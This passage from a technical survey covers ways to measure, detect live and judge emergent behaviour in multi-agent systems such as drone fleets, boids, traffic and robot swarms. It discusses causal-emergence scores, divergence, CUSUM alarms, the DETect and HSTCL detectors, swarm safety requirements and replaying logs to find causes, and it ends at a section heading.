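The almost random boids pose a different problem, because they also score above zero. Two coins that are tossed and then left on a table help explain how this can happen. The marker is whether the coins match. Its current value predicts its later value perfectly, because nobody touches the coins, and one coin alone gives no information about whether the two match. So Ψ = 1 bit, the same as for the two drones that coordinated their heights.

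This follows from the definition, because no single coin carries the marker's information. But emergent behaviour in the engineering sense arises from interactions, and the coins do not interact, so a positive Ψ is not enough to establish emergent behaviour in that sense.

An analyst with several recordings can guard against this by shuffling the runs, so that one component's track is paired with another's from a different run and the two cannot have affected each other. The drones' tracks no longer keep their parity after shuffling, and their score falls from 1 bit to zero, while the coins' score stays at 1 bit. Only the part of a score that disappears after shuffling is evidence that the components affected one another or responded to something they shared within a run.

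The correction for double counting adds another uncertainty, because researchers disagree on how to calculate the shared information R. Sas and colleagues use the smallest amount of information that any single component carries about the marker's future. This is quick to calculate, and they report that the various methods tend to give similar results in practice. But it assumes the largest possible overlap. If ten coins lie on a table and the marker is the full list of heads and tails, the marker carries 10 bits about its own future and each coin carries 1, so Ψ is correctly zero. The coins share no information, but the method sets R at 1 bit because each coin carries that much, and this raises the corrected score to 9 bits.

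The result for the fish depends entirely on R. The score rose by 0.99, nine times the estimated overlap of 0.11. Fish in a school swim alike, so much of that overlap is probably real. But the centre of mass is an average of all ten positions, so each fish would carry some information about it even if the fish ignored one another. A comparison with shuffled tracks would show how much of the 0.98 comes from schooling.

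Calling a result "causal" also claims more than most recordings can support. Mediano and colleagues explain that the same formulas can describe either cause or prediction, depending on where the probabilities come from. The result can describe causes if an experimenter sets the components' states and observes what follows, but it generally describes prediction if the analyst only has records of what happened. The two interpretations agree when the record includes every relevant variable, but no record of a city street is that complete.

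### What counts as a part

All these scores also depend on how the analyst divides the system into parts. In the example with two drones, the parts were the heights of drone 1 and drone 2. The same record could instead list the height of drone 1 and whether the two heights match. This loses no information, because the height of drone 2 follows from those two columns. But one of the parts is now the marker itself, so the sum to subtract is 1 bit and Ψ falls to zero.

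Mediano and colleagues defend this as a feature of the theory. They argue that the theory is about the relation between a whole and its parts, so a different set of parts should give a different answer. This defence is reasonable for machines, because a drone is an obvious unit and nobody would normally propose the second description. But it leaves open how to describe each drone. Sas and colleagues used changes in each boid's distance from the centre of mass instead of its raw position, partly to remove information that the positions shared simply because the boids flew in the same limited space. Two teams with the same recording could choose different descriptions and get different scores.

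Most published results compare the group with single components. A stricter test compares it with every pair or every set of three. If three drones keep their parity (whether the number of them in a given state is odd or even), observing any two gives no information about it, so the regularity passes the test with pairs. Rosas and colleagues' definition allows for these stricter tests, but a group of ten has 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, and the test becomes harder to pass as the sets grow.

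### Distance from normal behaviour

An operator may care more about whether a group's behaviour has changed than about how organised it is. Entropy, as a measure of order, can miss such a change. Suppose that in the baseline 70% of a fleet's flights head north and 10% head in each of the other three directions. If one afternoon 70% head south and 10% head in each of the others, the entropy is the same even though the fleet's main direction has reversed.

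The Kullback–Leibler divergence picks this up. It compares current shares p with baseline shares q:

D = p₁ log₂ (p₁/q₁) + p₂ log₂ (p₂/q₂) + ….

If the shares are the same, D is zero. For the fleet that turned round, it is 0.7 log₂ 7 + 0.1 log₂ (1/7), or about 1.68 bits. For the eight drones at the start of this section, it is 1.46 bits, which equals the drop in entropy because their baseline was an even spread. Fisch, Janicke and colleagues (2010) refined the measurement of emergence with divergences of this general kind. Their paper, *Quantitative Emergence*, has the same main title as Mnif and Müller-Schloer's.

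In *Measuring Self-organisation at Runtime*, Tomforde, Kantert and Sick apply the divergence to messages. Their method needs only the sender, receiver, size and time of each message, so it suits a system whose components belong to different owners who keep their software private. They describe traffic lights that negotiate with their neighbours to form "green waves", in which a driver meets one green light after another. When the commuter traffic reverses around midday, the lights have to find new partners, and the pattern of messages changes. They explain how the measure should respond but report no measurements.

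The baseline can be the period just before the current one or a fixed period at the start. A recent baseline makes slow drift hard to see, because each period differs only slightly from the last. A fixed baseline shows drift more clearly but can make oscillation harder to spot, so Tomforde and colleagues suggest using both. They also acknowledge that the method can miss emergent behaviour when every component contacts every other at regular intervals, because the messages look the same whatever the group decides. The divergence is infinite if an event occurs that never occurred in the baseline, so in practice analysts assign a small probability to unseen events.

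*A Quantification Approach for Transferability in Lifelike Computing Systems* (Goller and Tomforde, 2023) uses the divergence to follow how components change their own settings. The software compares each component's recent settings with its earlier ones and counts the component as active if the divergence exceeds a threshold. It then tracks how much the number of active components fluctuates. A peak suggests that the group is adapting unusually. Goller and Tomforde regard the absolute values as unimportant and look only for notable changes over time, which is sensible because the values depend heavily on the threshold and the length of the period.

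Divergence is probably the most practical of these measures for an operator, since "different from last month" is easy to understand and doesn't require a theory of emergence. But a new delivery contract, a week of storms or a single drone with a broken compass can also cause divergence, so someone should investigate whether interactions caused the change.

### Patterns in space and patterns in tracks

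Some measures are based on the shape of a group. *Quantifying Emergent Behaviors in Agent-Based Models using Mean Information Gain* (Rodríguez-Falcón and Stucchi, 2025) simulates agents on a grid. At each step, an agent moves one cell towards another agent it can see, or moves at random if it sees none. The group collapses to a point, forms oscillating clusters, wanders as a loose crowd, or shows no pattern, depending on how far the agents can see and whether they can share a cell.

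Mean information gain is the uncertainty that remains about whether a cell is occupied once someone knows whether the neighbouring cell is:

G = −Σ P(x, y) log₂ P(x | y),

where x is the state of the cell, y is the state of its neighbour, and the sum runs over all combinations. It ranges from 0 to 1 bit. The averages were 0.119 for the collapse, 0.135 for the oscillating clusters, 0.928 for the wandering crowd and 0.978 for the patternless case.

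The measure clearly separates the two low values from the two high ones, but barely distinguishes the values within each pair. The values for the collapse and the clusters overlap given the spread between runs. The wandering crowd, the most interesting case of coordination, scores almost as high as disorder. Rodríguez-Falcón and Stucchi had to plot the agents' average position to tell these two apart. It travelled across the grid for the wandering crowd and stayed near its starting point for disorder.

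Even the gap between the pairs may partly reflect how many cells are occupied, rather than order alone. A grid with agents on a random 2% of its cells has a mean information gain of about 0.14 bits, because "empty" is nearly always the right guess. The value falls for the same reason when agents pile up on a few cells. Comparisons are therefore reliable only between groups that occupy a similar share of the grid.

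Faruque and Ahmed (2024), in *Singular knee identification to support emergence recognition*, instead examine how far the tracks can be compressed. They put the positions into a table with one column per moment and two rows per agent, one for each direction of movement, then adjust every row to the same average and spread. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, rewrites this table as a sum of simple patterns and gives the strength of each.

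If 50 drones fly in perfect formation, they all move identically, so two patterns can reproduce all 100 rows of position data. A graph of the patterns' strengths in descending order drops steeply and then runs flat, with a sharp bend that Faruque and Ahmed call the knee. If the positions are pure noise, no pattern stands out and the line slopes gently down with little bend. The angle at the knee therefore indicates how organised the group is. It is close to 180° for noise and smaller for a more organised group.

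In 275 simulated runs of 50 agents, the angle was about 180° for pure noise, 150° when the noise acted on the agents' velocity and 120° when it acted on their acceleration. Flocking models gave smaller angles still. Faruque and Ahmed also tested one-dimensional relatives of the Game of Life, where the angle was about 140° for rigid patterns, 155° to 160° for the intermediate region that many researchers associate with emergence, and nearly 180° for chaos. So 140° indicates strong order in one kind of system and noisy movement in the other, and they do not offer a threshold that works for both.

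Noise in an agent's acceleration produces a marked knee even without interaction between agents, because the agent moves smoothly and a smooth track is easy to compress. The angle therefore reflects both each agent's own momentum and coordination between agents. Vehicles and drones all have momentum, so a small angle is weak evidence of group behaviour unless the analyst compares it with the angle for vehicles that move independently.

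The method's only test on real animals used a 41-frame phone video of 18 birds. The flock's angle fell between those for the two kinds of noise, and Faruque and Ahmed link this to the short recording. In theory, the strengths for a table of pure noise with m rows and n columns lie between 1 − √(m/n) and 1 + √(m/n). For the simulations this range is 0.55 to 1.45, and a real pattern can exceed it. For the birds it is 0.06 to 1.94, so patterns of very different strength all fall within it.

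### Markers, data and harm

Most of these methods require the analyst to choose a marker or some other quantity first, and a poor choice can hide a strong regularity. If the marker for the two drones that keep their parity were "Is at least one of them high?", Ψ would be 0.07 bits instead of 1. With Rosas and colleagues' theorem, an analyst who can calculate the synergy between the components can tell whether any emergent marker exists without choosing one.

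That calculation needs far more data. Ten drones with four possible headings have 4¹⁰, or about a million, joint states. At one observation per second, it would take at least 12 days to see each state once. The simpler Ψ compares one drone at a time with the marker, so if the marker also has four values, there are only 16 combinations to count for each drone. This is why researchers use Ψ on large groups, although they must choose a marker and correct for double counting.

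Collecting more data requires a longer recording, during which the behaviour may change. Sas and colleagues used 10,000 frames for each school of fish, which is just over eight minutes of film. A single score averages over that whole period, so a 20-second jam might barely affect the score. Scoring shorter periods would isolate the jam but make each estimate less reliable. Either way, someone must have the whole record, which is rarely the case while a system with several owners is running.

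None of the measures accounts for the group's purpose. When seven of eight drones turn north, the entropy drops by 1.46 bits whether they are flying to a flood or following a neighbour with a faulty compass. A score can even be lowest when the harm is greatest. In a permanent deadlock, nothing in the record changes, so the marker's value is never uncertain. Its mutual information with its own future is therefore zero, and so is Ψ.

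## How can it be detected live when no one sees the whole system?

Suppose drones from six councils are watching a flood and begin to crowd over the same bridge. Each council can follow its own drones and each drone can sense its nearest neighbours, but nobody has all the positions. By the time someone has collected the records and calculated an entropy or a causal score, the drones may have collided. Live detection can only use the data that arrive in time, which depend on how the monitoring is arranged.

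### Three ways to arrange a monitor

*A Hierarchical Framework with Spatio-Temporal Consistency Learning for Emergence Detection* (Chen, Du and Wang, 2024) sorts existing methods by how the monitoring software gets its information.

In one design, a single monitor reads the state of every component. Most of the entropy, divergence and causal measures need this, and so does Faruque and Ahmed's knee. Such a monitor can find a pattern that no component could notice alone, if the pattern shows up in the chosen marker. A taxi company that owns all its cars can build one, but six councils would all have to agree to send their data to the same place. The calculation would also leave out any drone that lost its radio link.

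Another design uses fixed sensors to detect known patterns. For example, a roadside camera can count cars and raise an alarm when a queue forms. The camera counts every car regardless of who owns it, so it works without anyone's cooperation. But someone has to decide beforehand which patterns the sensors should detect and where to place them, so Chen and colleagues consider this design unsuitable for unknown emergent behaviour.

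Software written or trained for particular patterns has the same limitation even without fixed sensors. Boukehila, Taleb and Benazzouz (2021) proposed an algorithm that detects flocking in a running simulation of boids from the interactions between the boids. *Detecting emergent behavior in complex systems* takes a first step towards using supervised learning, in which software learns from examples that people have labelled. According to its abstract, existing live methods either apply to few kinds of model or work poorly on large ones. Supervised learning may help with both problems, but there is little reason to expect it to recognise a behaviour that nobody has labelled.

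In the remaining design, each component, such as a car or drone, compares its own movement with its surroundings and sends a short message when the relation between them changes. This can work because group behaviour usually affects the group's members. For example, a driver can choose a speed on an open road but has to match the car in front in a jam. Nobody needs to define a jam in advance, and the owners don't have to share full records.

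The reports show that something has changed, but not what it is or whether it does any harm. They also miss behaviour that doesn't change any component's surroundings. If the councils' drones all happened to avoid the same part of the valley, each could still be flying normally at a normal distance from its neighbours, and so would have nothing to report. A central monitor that tracked the area covered would find the gap.

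### Deciding when the numbers have shifted

All three designs produce a stream of numbers, such as the number of reports per second. Change-point detection finds the moment when the statistics of such a stream shift. An analyst with the complete record can compare the data before and after any moment. An online detector has only the data received so far, so after each new number it must either raise the alarm or wait for more evidence.

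A common method is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM. The software keeps a running sum and updates it at every step:

new sum = max(0, old sum + reports − baseline − allowance).

The baseline is the normal number of reports, and the allowance is the excess that the operator is willing to ignore. The alarm sounds when the sum exceeds a chosen alarm level. With a baseline of 5 reports a step, an allowance of 2 and an alarm level of 10, the calculation could go as follows:

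| Step | Reports | Reports − 7 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 13 | 6 | 13 |

The sum never falls below zero, so a quiet hour can't build up a negative total that would delay a later alarm. The alarm sounds at the fifth step, when the sum passes 10.

A simple rule such as "sound the alarm above 12 reports" would have triggered an alarm at the same step. But if the reports had settled at 9, nearly twice the baseline, it would never have triggered one, whereas the cumulative sum would have grown by 2 at each step and passed 10 at the sixth. A steady 7 reports would add nothing to the sum, because the allowance offsets the whole increase.

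A higher alarm level gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. How much it gains depends on how the reports vary in normal operation. In the simplest case, they arrive independently of one another and average 5 a step. With one step per second, the figures are roughly these:

| Alarm level | Delay after reports rise to a steady 9 | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 seconds | 77 minutes |
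| 15 | 8 seconds | 31 hours |
| 20 | 11 seconds | 1 month |

Raising the level by 5 adds only two or three seconds to the delay and makes false alarms about 24 times rarer. These figures hold only if the reports are independent. If components always reported in pairs, the same increase would make false alarms only about five times rarer. Drones that consult their neighbours will tend to report together, and a single gust can turn fifty drones at once. An operator should therefore set the alarm level from records of real operation, and should expect more false alarms than a calculation that assumes independence gives.

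The allowance involves a similar choice. If reports held steady at 9, reducing it from 2 to 1 would trigger the alarm at the fourth step instead of the sixth, but chance fluctuations would also add up more easily. The best settings depend on what happens after an alarm. A false alarm does little harm if it only makes a person look at a screen, but it could lead to deaths if it grounds every drone over a flood.

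Adjusting a monitor's settings can't make up for a wrong baseline. A monitor switched on during a traffic jam will treat the jam as normal and may sound the alarm when the jam clears. Like the divergence, an alarm doesn't show whether interactions caused the change.

### How DETect works

*Decentralised Detection of Emergence in Complex Adaptive Systems* (O'Toole, Nallur and Clarke, 2017) describes DETect, a method in which the system's components do most of the detecting. Chen and colleagues use the example of cars in a city to explain its steps.

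Each car first records its own speed and direction over a recent period. It also records its neighbours' average speed and direction, how many neighbours it has, and how far away the nearest one is. Pairing each of the two quantities for the car with each of the four for its neighbours gives eight pairs to compare.

The software then uses linear regression to fit a straight line to each pair, for example to predict the car's speed from its neighbours' average speed. It calculates a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if the two were unrelated. On an open road, where drivers choose their own speeds, the p-value might be 0.6. In a jam it might drop below 0.01, because every car has to move with the others.

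Next, the software applies a CUSUM test to each series of p-values. If any of the eight shifts noticeably, the car treats its relation to its neighbours as changed. Because the software tests many pairs, nobody has to know beforehand which one matters, but the risk of a false signal is higher. If each pair had a 1% risk of a false signal in a given period and the pairs were independent, the risk of at least one false signal among the eight would be 7.7%.

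The car then compares its evidence with a neighbour's. It keeps a number between 0 and 1, which O'Toole and colleagues call its belief, for how strongly the evidence points to an emergent event. At each step it picks a random neighbour, averages the two beliefs and mixes in its own latest finding, which counts as 1 for a change and 0 for no change. Suppose its belief is 0.2, the neighbour's is 0.6, and it has just detected a change. The average is 0.4, and if its own finding has a weight of 5%, the new belief is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.43. A car that brakes hard for a cat will therefore not raise the alarm alone, because its neighbours have detected no change and averaging with their low beliefs lowers its own.

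Finally, a car whose belief exceeds a threshold sends a report. When the number of reports rises markedly, DETect flags that an emergent state has formed or ended.

Researchers disagree about who does this final count. O'Toole (2016), who introduced DETect in the thesis *Decentralised detection of emergence in complex adaptive systems*, says that it needs no central monitor because the components reach a shared conclusion among themselves. Chen and colleagues reply that something has to collect the reports, and call DETect a distributed method with "a weak center".

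They support this with a calculation. Repeated averaging brings all the components to the same value if messages can travel between any two of them, directly or through others, the links stay the same for long enough, and no new observations arrive meanwhile. Moving vehicles rarely meet these conditions. For example, if a hill blocks messages between two groups of drones, the groups would settle on different values, and neither would have information about the other.

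This objection is convincing for a city or a wide valley. It matters less for a compact swarm in constant radio contact, or when a local answer is enough. For example, a car can slow down when data from nearby cars shows that traffic is bunching, even if it has no data from the other side of town.

O'Toole tested the method in three simulations:

| Simulation | Detected when the emergent state formed? | Detected when it ended? |
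|---|---|---|
| Flocking | Yes | No |
| Pedestrians walking in opposite directions | Yes | Yes |
| Road traffic | Yes | Yes |

He concludes that DETect generally meets its aims but is less widely applicable to detecting the end of an emergent state. An operator who restricts flights when drones bunch together may therefore be unable to use it to determine when it is safe to lift the restriction.

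### Adding location and learning

Chen and colleagues point out two weaknesses in DETect. It counts reports but ignores where they come from, so 200 reports scattered across a city have the same effect as 200 from ten neighbouring streets, though only the clustered reports look like a spreading jam. It also looks only for linear relationships.

A straight-line regression can miss a relationship like the one among the drones that keep their parity. Suppose three drones fly high or low at random, except that the number flying high is always even. Each drone then flies high exactly when the other two are at different heights. When it is high, its neighbours' average height is in the middle, and when it is low, their average is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. The best straight line is therefore flat, so the regression detects no relationship, even though the neighbours' heights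 completely determine the drone's own.

Chen and colleagues' method, HSTCL (called HiSTCLED in an earlier version of the paper), has three layers: the components, monitors that each cover one region, and a global monitor. A component can sense and communicate with only those components within a certain distance, and it can send out only a single score between 0 and 1. Sharing so little would suit owners who want to keep their records private.

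Each component runs a neural network that turns its own recent movements and those of its neighbours into a list of numbers that describes its situation. If this description changes sharply from one step to the next, the component's score goes up. The component also mixes in the average of its neighbours' scores and its own previous score, whereas DETect uses only one random neighbour.

Each regional monitor adds up the scores of the components in its area. The global monitor receives these totals as a kind of map, which a second neural network turns into a description of the whole system. The method signals a change when this description differs from the previous one by more than a threshold and then settles.

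Training these networks requires no labelled examples of jams or flocks. The training adjusts the first network so that a component's description over a short period resembles both its descriptions at each moment in that period and its neighbours' descriptions. The second network learns in the same way, with regions in place of neighbours. Once trained, the networks give steady descriptions while the system behaves as usual, so a sudden jump in the descriptions suggests that something about the whole system has changed.

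The networks could trivially pass this training by giving every component the same description all the time. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues use two copies of each network. The first learns to match the output of the second, which has a slightly different structure and is updated only slowly to follow the first.

### How well do the two methods perform?

Chen and colleagues tested both methods in the same three kinds of simulation that O'Toole had used. The traffic simulation combined simulated driving with real car records on a map of Manhattan with 6,657 junctions. They ran each kind 20 times, using five runs for training, five for choosing settings and ten for the final test. They used a separate measure of the whole system, such as the number of congested road segments, to establish when the emergent states really began and ended. Software found the change points in the complete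 record of that measure, and the researchers checked them by hand.

They scored each method with

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of alarms that were correct and recall is the share of true changes that the method found. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Simulation | Components | Emergent state | F1 of DETect | F1 of HSTCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 150 | A flock | 0.49 | 0.78 |
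| Pedestrians | 382 | Lanes of people walking in opposite directions | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| Cars | 2,522 | Widespread congestion | 0.35 | 0.39 |

HSTCL is clearly better than DETect for birds and pedestrians. For cars, the margin is 0.04, which is smaller than the standard deviation of DETect's score (about 0.09), but Chen and colleagues report the improvements as statistically significant.

DETect did worst on pedestrians, one of the two cases in which O'Toole had detected both the beginning and the end of the emergent state. The results are compatible because the tests measured different things. The original evaluation checked whether DETect signalled more events during emergent periods than outside them. Chen and colleagues also required each signal to come close to the moment of change, as a timely warning must.

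An alarm counted as correct if it fell within 20 steps of a true change. A traffic run has 1,200 evaluation steps and about ten true changes, and the 20 steps appear to be evaluation steps too. If so, an alarm would count as correct during about a third of the run, and 25 alarms raised at random would score about 0.36. HSTCL's 0.39 for cars would then be only slightly better than guessing, and DETect's 0.35 would be no better. Random alarms would score about 0.42 in the pedestrian simulation, so HSTCL's 0.94 there reflects real detection.

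The F1 score also hides the trade-off between missed changes and false alarms. A detector that finds four of ten changes and raises six false alarms scores 0.40, and so does one that finds eight and raises 22 false alarms. An operator guarding against collisions might well prefer the second, while one who has to stop traffic after every alarm would prefer the first. Chen and colleagues set HSTCL's threshold to give the highest F1 in the runs reserved for choosing settings, which is a fair way to compare methods but not necessarily how an operator should set an alarm.

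This step also weakens the claim that the method works without labels. The networks don't need any, but the threshold came from runs where the researchers already knew when the flocks and jams had formed. An operator looking for a behaviour nobody has seen before has no such runs. They could set the threshold from normal records alone by deciding how many false alarms to accept, but the published scores don't show how well that would work.

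Much of HSTCL's advantage probably comes from its layers. When Chen and colleagues removed the system-level detection, the average F1 fell by about 0.09. When they also made each component ignore its neighbours' movements, it fell by a further 0.03. They then put four other neural-network methods into the same layered framework, and all four beat DETect on birds and pedestrians. The best scored 0.92 on pedestrians, almost as high as HSTCL.

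Of the grids tried for dividing the city into regions, from 5 by 5 to 30 by 30, the 20 by 20 grid worked best. Large regions blur the location of a jam, and small ones contain too few cars to give a stable total. Detection of traffic jams also improved as each car gave more weight to its own observations, but became much worse when the cars ignored their neighbours' scores altogether.

On the pedestrian data, the global monitor's F1 was highest when it looked back over 60 steps, but Chen and colleagues settled on 40 because longer periods take more computing time and memory. This is a sensible compromise for a live monitor, since a slightly more accurate answer is of little use if it arrives late.

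### Individual oddities and the move out of simulation

*On Multi-entity, Multivariate Quickest Change Point Detection* (2025) proposes a related method for monitoring crowds where video is impractical. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then reconstructs it. A network trained on normal behaviour reconstructs unfamiliar behaviour badly, so the size of the error indicates how unusual each individual's behaviour is. The software combines these errors into one score for the whole system and applies statistical tests, including CUSUM.

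The score uses the variance of the errors as well as their average, which helps when only a few individuals are affected. If 100 drones each have an error of 1 and five of them jump to 6, the average rises only from 1 to 1.25, which might be mistaken for noise, but the variance rises from zero to about 1.2. The method still depends on individuals behaving unusually, so the errors may not change if a harmful pattern consists entirely of movements that are normal for each individual, as with the drones that all avoid one part of the valley.

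The published results for DETect and HSTCL come from simulations. Chen and colleagues give three reasons for not using real data. Someone has to understand an emergent behaviour well enough to label when it starts and stops, recording every component continuously for a long time is hard, and the available recordings may not be varied enough. They plan to test HSTCL on live data from connected devices.

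They note that their simulations also left out lost and delayed messages, components that join or leave, and groups that mix different kinds of component, all of which such a test would involve. Lost messages are a particular problem for a method that relies on reports, because crowding can overload the radio channel that the components share. Fewer reports might then get through just as the danger rises, and a test that looks only for an increase, like the CUSUM calculation above, would raise no alarm. An operator could run a second CUSUM test for unusually few reports, or have every component send a regular signal and treat a missing signal as a warning.

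## How is a detected behaviour judged harmful, harmless or useful?

An alarm from a change-point detector shows that a group's behaviour has shifted, but the shift may be dangerous, trivial or welcome. To tell which, people need limits they agreed on beforehand, and usually an explanation of how the behaviour arose. Suppose the alarm comes from a large version of the robot cloakroom described earlier, where fifty robots are carrying guests' coats and five have stopped at a doorway.

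### Limits on the group

Safety standards for robots mostly deal with individual machines. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, point out that these standards do not cover hazards that arise at the level of the swarm. They adapted an existing process for machine-learning components into one for swarms, with six stages:

1. **Scope.** Developers describe the swarm, its surroundings and its job, and identify hazards such as a blocked route.
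2. **Requirements.** They turn the hazards into measurable limits on the group.
3. **Data.** They decide which conditions the tests must cover and what each robot can know. In the cloakroom, a robot receives data only from robots within five metres.
4. **Behaviour.** They write rules for the individual robots and test whether the group does its job.
5. **Verification.** They check the group against the safety limits.
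6. **Deployment.** They install the rules on the real robots, test them in realistic conditions and keep a log of the ways in which real use may differ from the tests.

Each stage contributes part of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers return to an earlier stage whenever they find a problem.

The example requirements cover performance, adaptability, the environment and human safety. The swarm must have fewer than one collision a day at speeds above 0.5 metres per second when nothing is broken, and fewer than two a day when something is. Robots must slow to below 0.25 metres per second within three metres of a guest. Fewer than five robots may ask a trained worker for help at the same time.

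Two of the adaptability requirements apply to the five robots that have now waited at the doorway for 12 seconds. The first requires every robot outside the delivery site to move at least once every 100 seconds, and all five still have 88 seconds left to do so. The second, from the Bristol trials, requires that fewer than 10% of the swarm stand still outside the delivery site for more than 10 seconds. Five of the 50 robots is exactly 10%, so the swarm has been breaking the second requirement for about two seconds, even though each robot meets the first.

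Monitoring software therefore has to check both kinds of rule. *Monitoring Local and Global Properties of Collective Adaptive Systems* presents an algorithm that does this while a system runs. It uses a logic in which engineers can state properties of single members and of the whole group.

The 10% limit is a rough guide to harm. Four robots blocking the only doorway would be 8% of the swarm and would break neither rule. Five robots paused in five empty corners would break the second. In a swarm of 1,000, 99 robots could stand still without breaking it. A limit on a particular place, such as the ban on entering the zone at the fire exit, avoids this problem.

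Abeywickrama and colleagues also list a looser limit of 20% but don't say when it applies. Their limits on collisions and on close encounters with people double when some robots are faulty, so the 20% limit is presumably for faulty swarms. If so, the same five robots would break the rule in a healthy swarm but not in one where some robots have broken wheels, and whoever judges the alarm has to know whether any robots are faulty.

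The team chose the thresholds based on the hazards, the available measurements and what the robots could realistically achieve. A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and the team checked all but one in a simulation of a laboratory four metres square. These checks support using the thresholds in tests, but they do not establish that a jam becomes dangerous at 10%. The breach at the doorway is a good reason to investigate whether anyone was at risk.

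### From a safety case to a monitor

A safety case relies on predictions about how people will use a system and how well it will work. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, propose deriving monitors from the safety case instead of monitoring whatever data are available. For every claim, engineers ask what could happen in operation to undermine it, what evidence would show that this had happened, and how to collect that evidence. They then choose a trigger, the point at which someone has to act.

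Their example is the part of a driverless car that detects objects. Some of the results are:

| Claim in the safety case | What could undermine it | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector meets its safety requirement | It performs worse in use than in tests | Missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the fleet | 10% above the rate in tests |
| The tests cover the intended conditions | Real conditions differ | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images unlike those in the tests |
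| The test vehicle represents the real ones | Someone has modified the vehicles | Changes to sensors and processors | Notice of a modification |
| The developers built the detector soundly | The software has changed since | Software version | An unapproved version is running |

Engineers call a quantity like the rate of missed pedestrians a safety performance indicator, because it shows whether a claim still holds in operation. In the example, the detector performed comfortably better in tests than the safety requirement, so a rate 10% above the test result still meets the requirement. The trigger therefore works as an early warning.

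A trigger this close to the normal rate needs a lot of data. Suppose the tests found two missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles, which puts the trigger at 2.2. Even if nothing has changed, about a third of 1,000-mile stretches will have three or more misses. Over 200,000 miles, the expected number of misses is 400, and the actual number will exceed 440 by chance only about 2% of the time. A hundred cars can cover that distance in a few weeks, but one car would take many years. The cars also can't count pedestrians they failed to detect, so the operating company needs another source, such as a second kind of sensor or people who review recordings.

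Once a trigger is reached, the organisation responsible for the system assesses the impact. The rate of missed pedestrians may have risen because the tests were unrepresentative, the surroundings have changed or another part of the car is performing badly. It may have risen in only one region. The trigger may also be wrong. The organisation then has to rebut the evidence or act on it. Possible rebuttals, according to Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, are that other sensors make up for the shortfall or that the problem arose in unusual conditions that are unlikely to recur. The second rebuttal is risky for emergent behaviour, which often depends on unusual combinations of conditions. A large fleet will meet such a combination again sooner than a single vehicle would.

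The same steps work for the cloakroom. The claim might be that guests can always get through the doorways. The assumption behind it is that robots which give way to each other soon find a gap. The indicator is the share of the swarm that is stationary, the threshold is 10%, and the response might be to send approaching robots another way while a person checks the doorway.

However, someone first has to put the claim about doorways into the safety case. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy give nine monitors for their car, and none covers how cars affect one another, because the example concerns only object detection. Their method systematically challenges the claims in a safety case, so it will produce no monitors for interaction if the safety case makes no claims about it. They illustrate the method with a simplified example and leave testing its effectiveness in operation to later studies.

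### Systems that check their own certified bounds

When a system is in trouble, people may not be able to assess its behaviour quickly enough. Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, propose that the system itself should detect when it has left, or is about to leave, the bounds within which a regulator certified it. If it has left them, it should try to keep the problem from getting worse. They call this self-certification, although the system does not issue itself a new certificate.

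To judge a detected behaviour, the system needs a safety model and a self model. The safety model contains the limits and assumptions from the system's certification, and the self model is an up-to-date description of the system's parts and what they can do. A runtime monitor, software that checks a running system against stated limits or a baseline, compares the two models.

In their example, a drone must send its flight status to the ground at least once a second. The self model contains the rule

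antenna works ⇔ drone can send and drone can receive,

where ⇔ means "if and only if". When the antenna suffers damage, the drone updates its self model. The monitor concludes that the drone can no longer send, so the requirement is broken, and alerts the software that makes the drone's decisions.

That conclusion does not strictly follow, because under this rule a broken antenna means the drone has lost the ability to send, to receive, or both. Fisher and colleagues allow for this by having the decision-making software next check whether the drone has lost only the ability to receive, in which case it can still report its status. Otherwise, the software looks for another way to continue safely, and if there is none, the drone makes an emergency landing.

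The proposal describes a design and reports no trials. Fisher and colleagues expect engineers to write the first monitors by hand, because software could not easily extract the limits from safety cases, which are long, informal documents. The design is also for a single machine. At the doorway, each robot could check itself and correctly find that it was within its own bounds. The five robots are close enough to exchange messages and count one another, but they would also need the swarm's total size, 50, to calculate that they had reached 10%.

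### Replaying the log and removing interactions

The right response to the doorway alarm depends on its cause. If one robot has a jammed wheel and four are queuing behind it, a technician can remove the broken robot. If all five are intact and got stuck giving way to one another, removing one may clear the doorway, but the blockage will probably recur.

An investigator can start by searching the records for earlier breaches. *Post-hoc Scenario-based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes software that finds driving situations in recorded data and marks each as passing or failing the requirements. In a trial on a controller for platoons (lines of vehicles that drive close together), the software revealed a previously unknown bug and a weakness concerning the intended operational design domain.

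Such a search shows when a rule was broken. To find out why, the investigator can replay the log with something changed. *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* defines a cause as an event that precedes another and without which the other would not have occurred. Programmers can test for a cause by rerunning the program without the first event and checking whether the second still occurs.

Suppose an investigator finds in the log that robot A gave way to B, B to C, and C to A, while D and E queued behind them. After 12 seconds, a timer made A back away and the doorway cleared. The investigator replays the scene in a simulator but makes A ignore B. A now drives through, C follows because it was waiting for A, and then B goes. The jam also disappears if B ignores C or if C ignores A. All three interactions were therefore necessary for the jam, and the fault lies in the rule for giving way.

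Whether E counts as a cause depends on which effect the investigator asks about. If the investigator removes E from the replay, A, B and C still get stuck with D behind them, but only four of the remaining 49 robots are stationary, so the swarm no longer breaks the 10% rule. E therefore helped cause the breach but not the jam, and an investigator who tested only for the breach might waste time on E.

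Removing one interaction at a time can also miss a cause. If two separate circles of robots each block the doorway, removing any single interaction leaves it blocked. The investigator can then try removing two at once, but this soon becomes impractical. Fifty robots have 2,450 possible interactions, counting A's reaction to B separately from B's reaction to A, and these form about three million pairs. The investigator can use the log to narrow the search to robots that were near enough to matter.

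A replay is reliable only if the log contains every sensor reading, message and random choice, and the software reacts to them the same way each time. Language-model agents often give different answers to the same input, which is one reason it is hard to assign blame among them.

### From a cause to a repair

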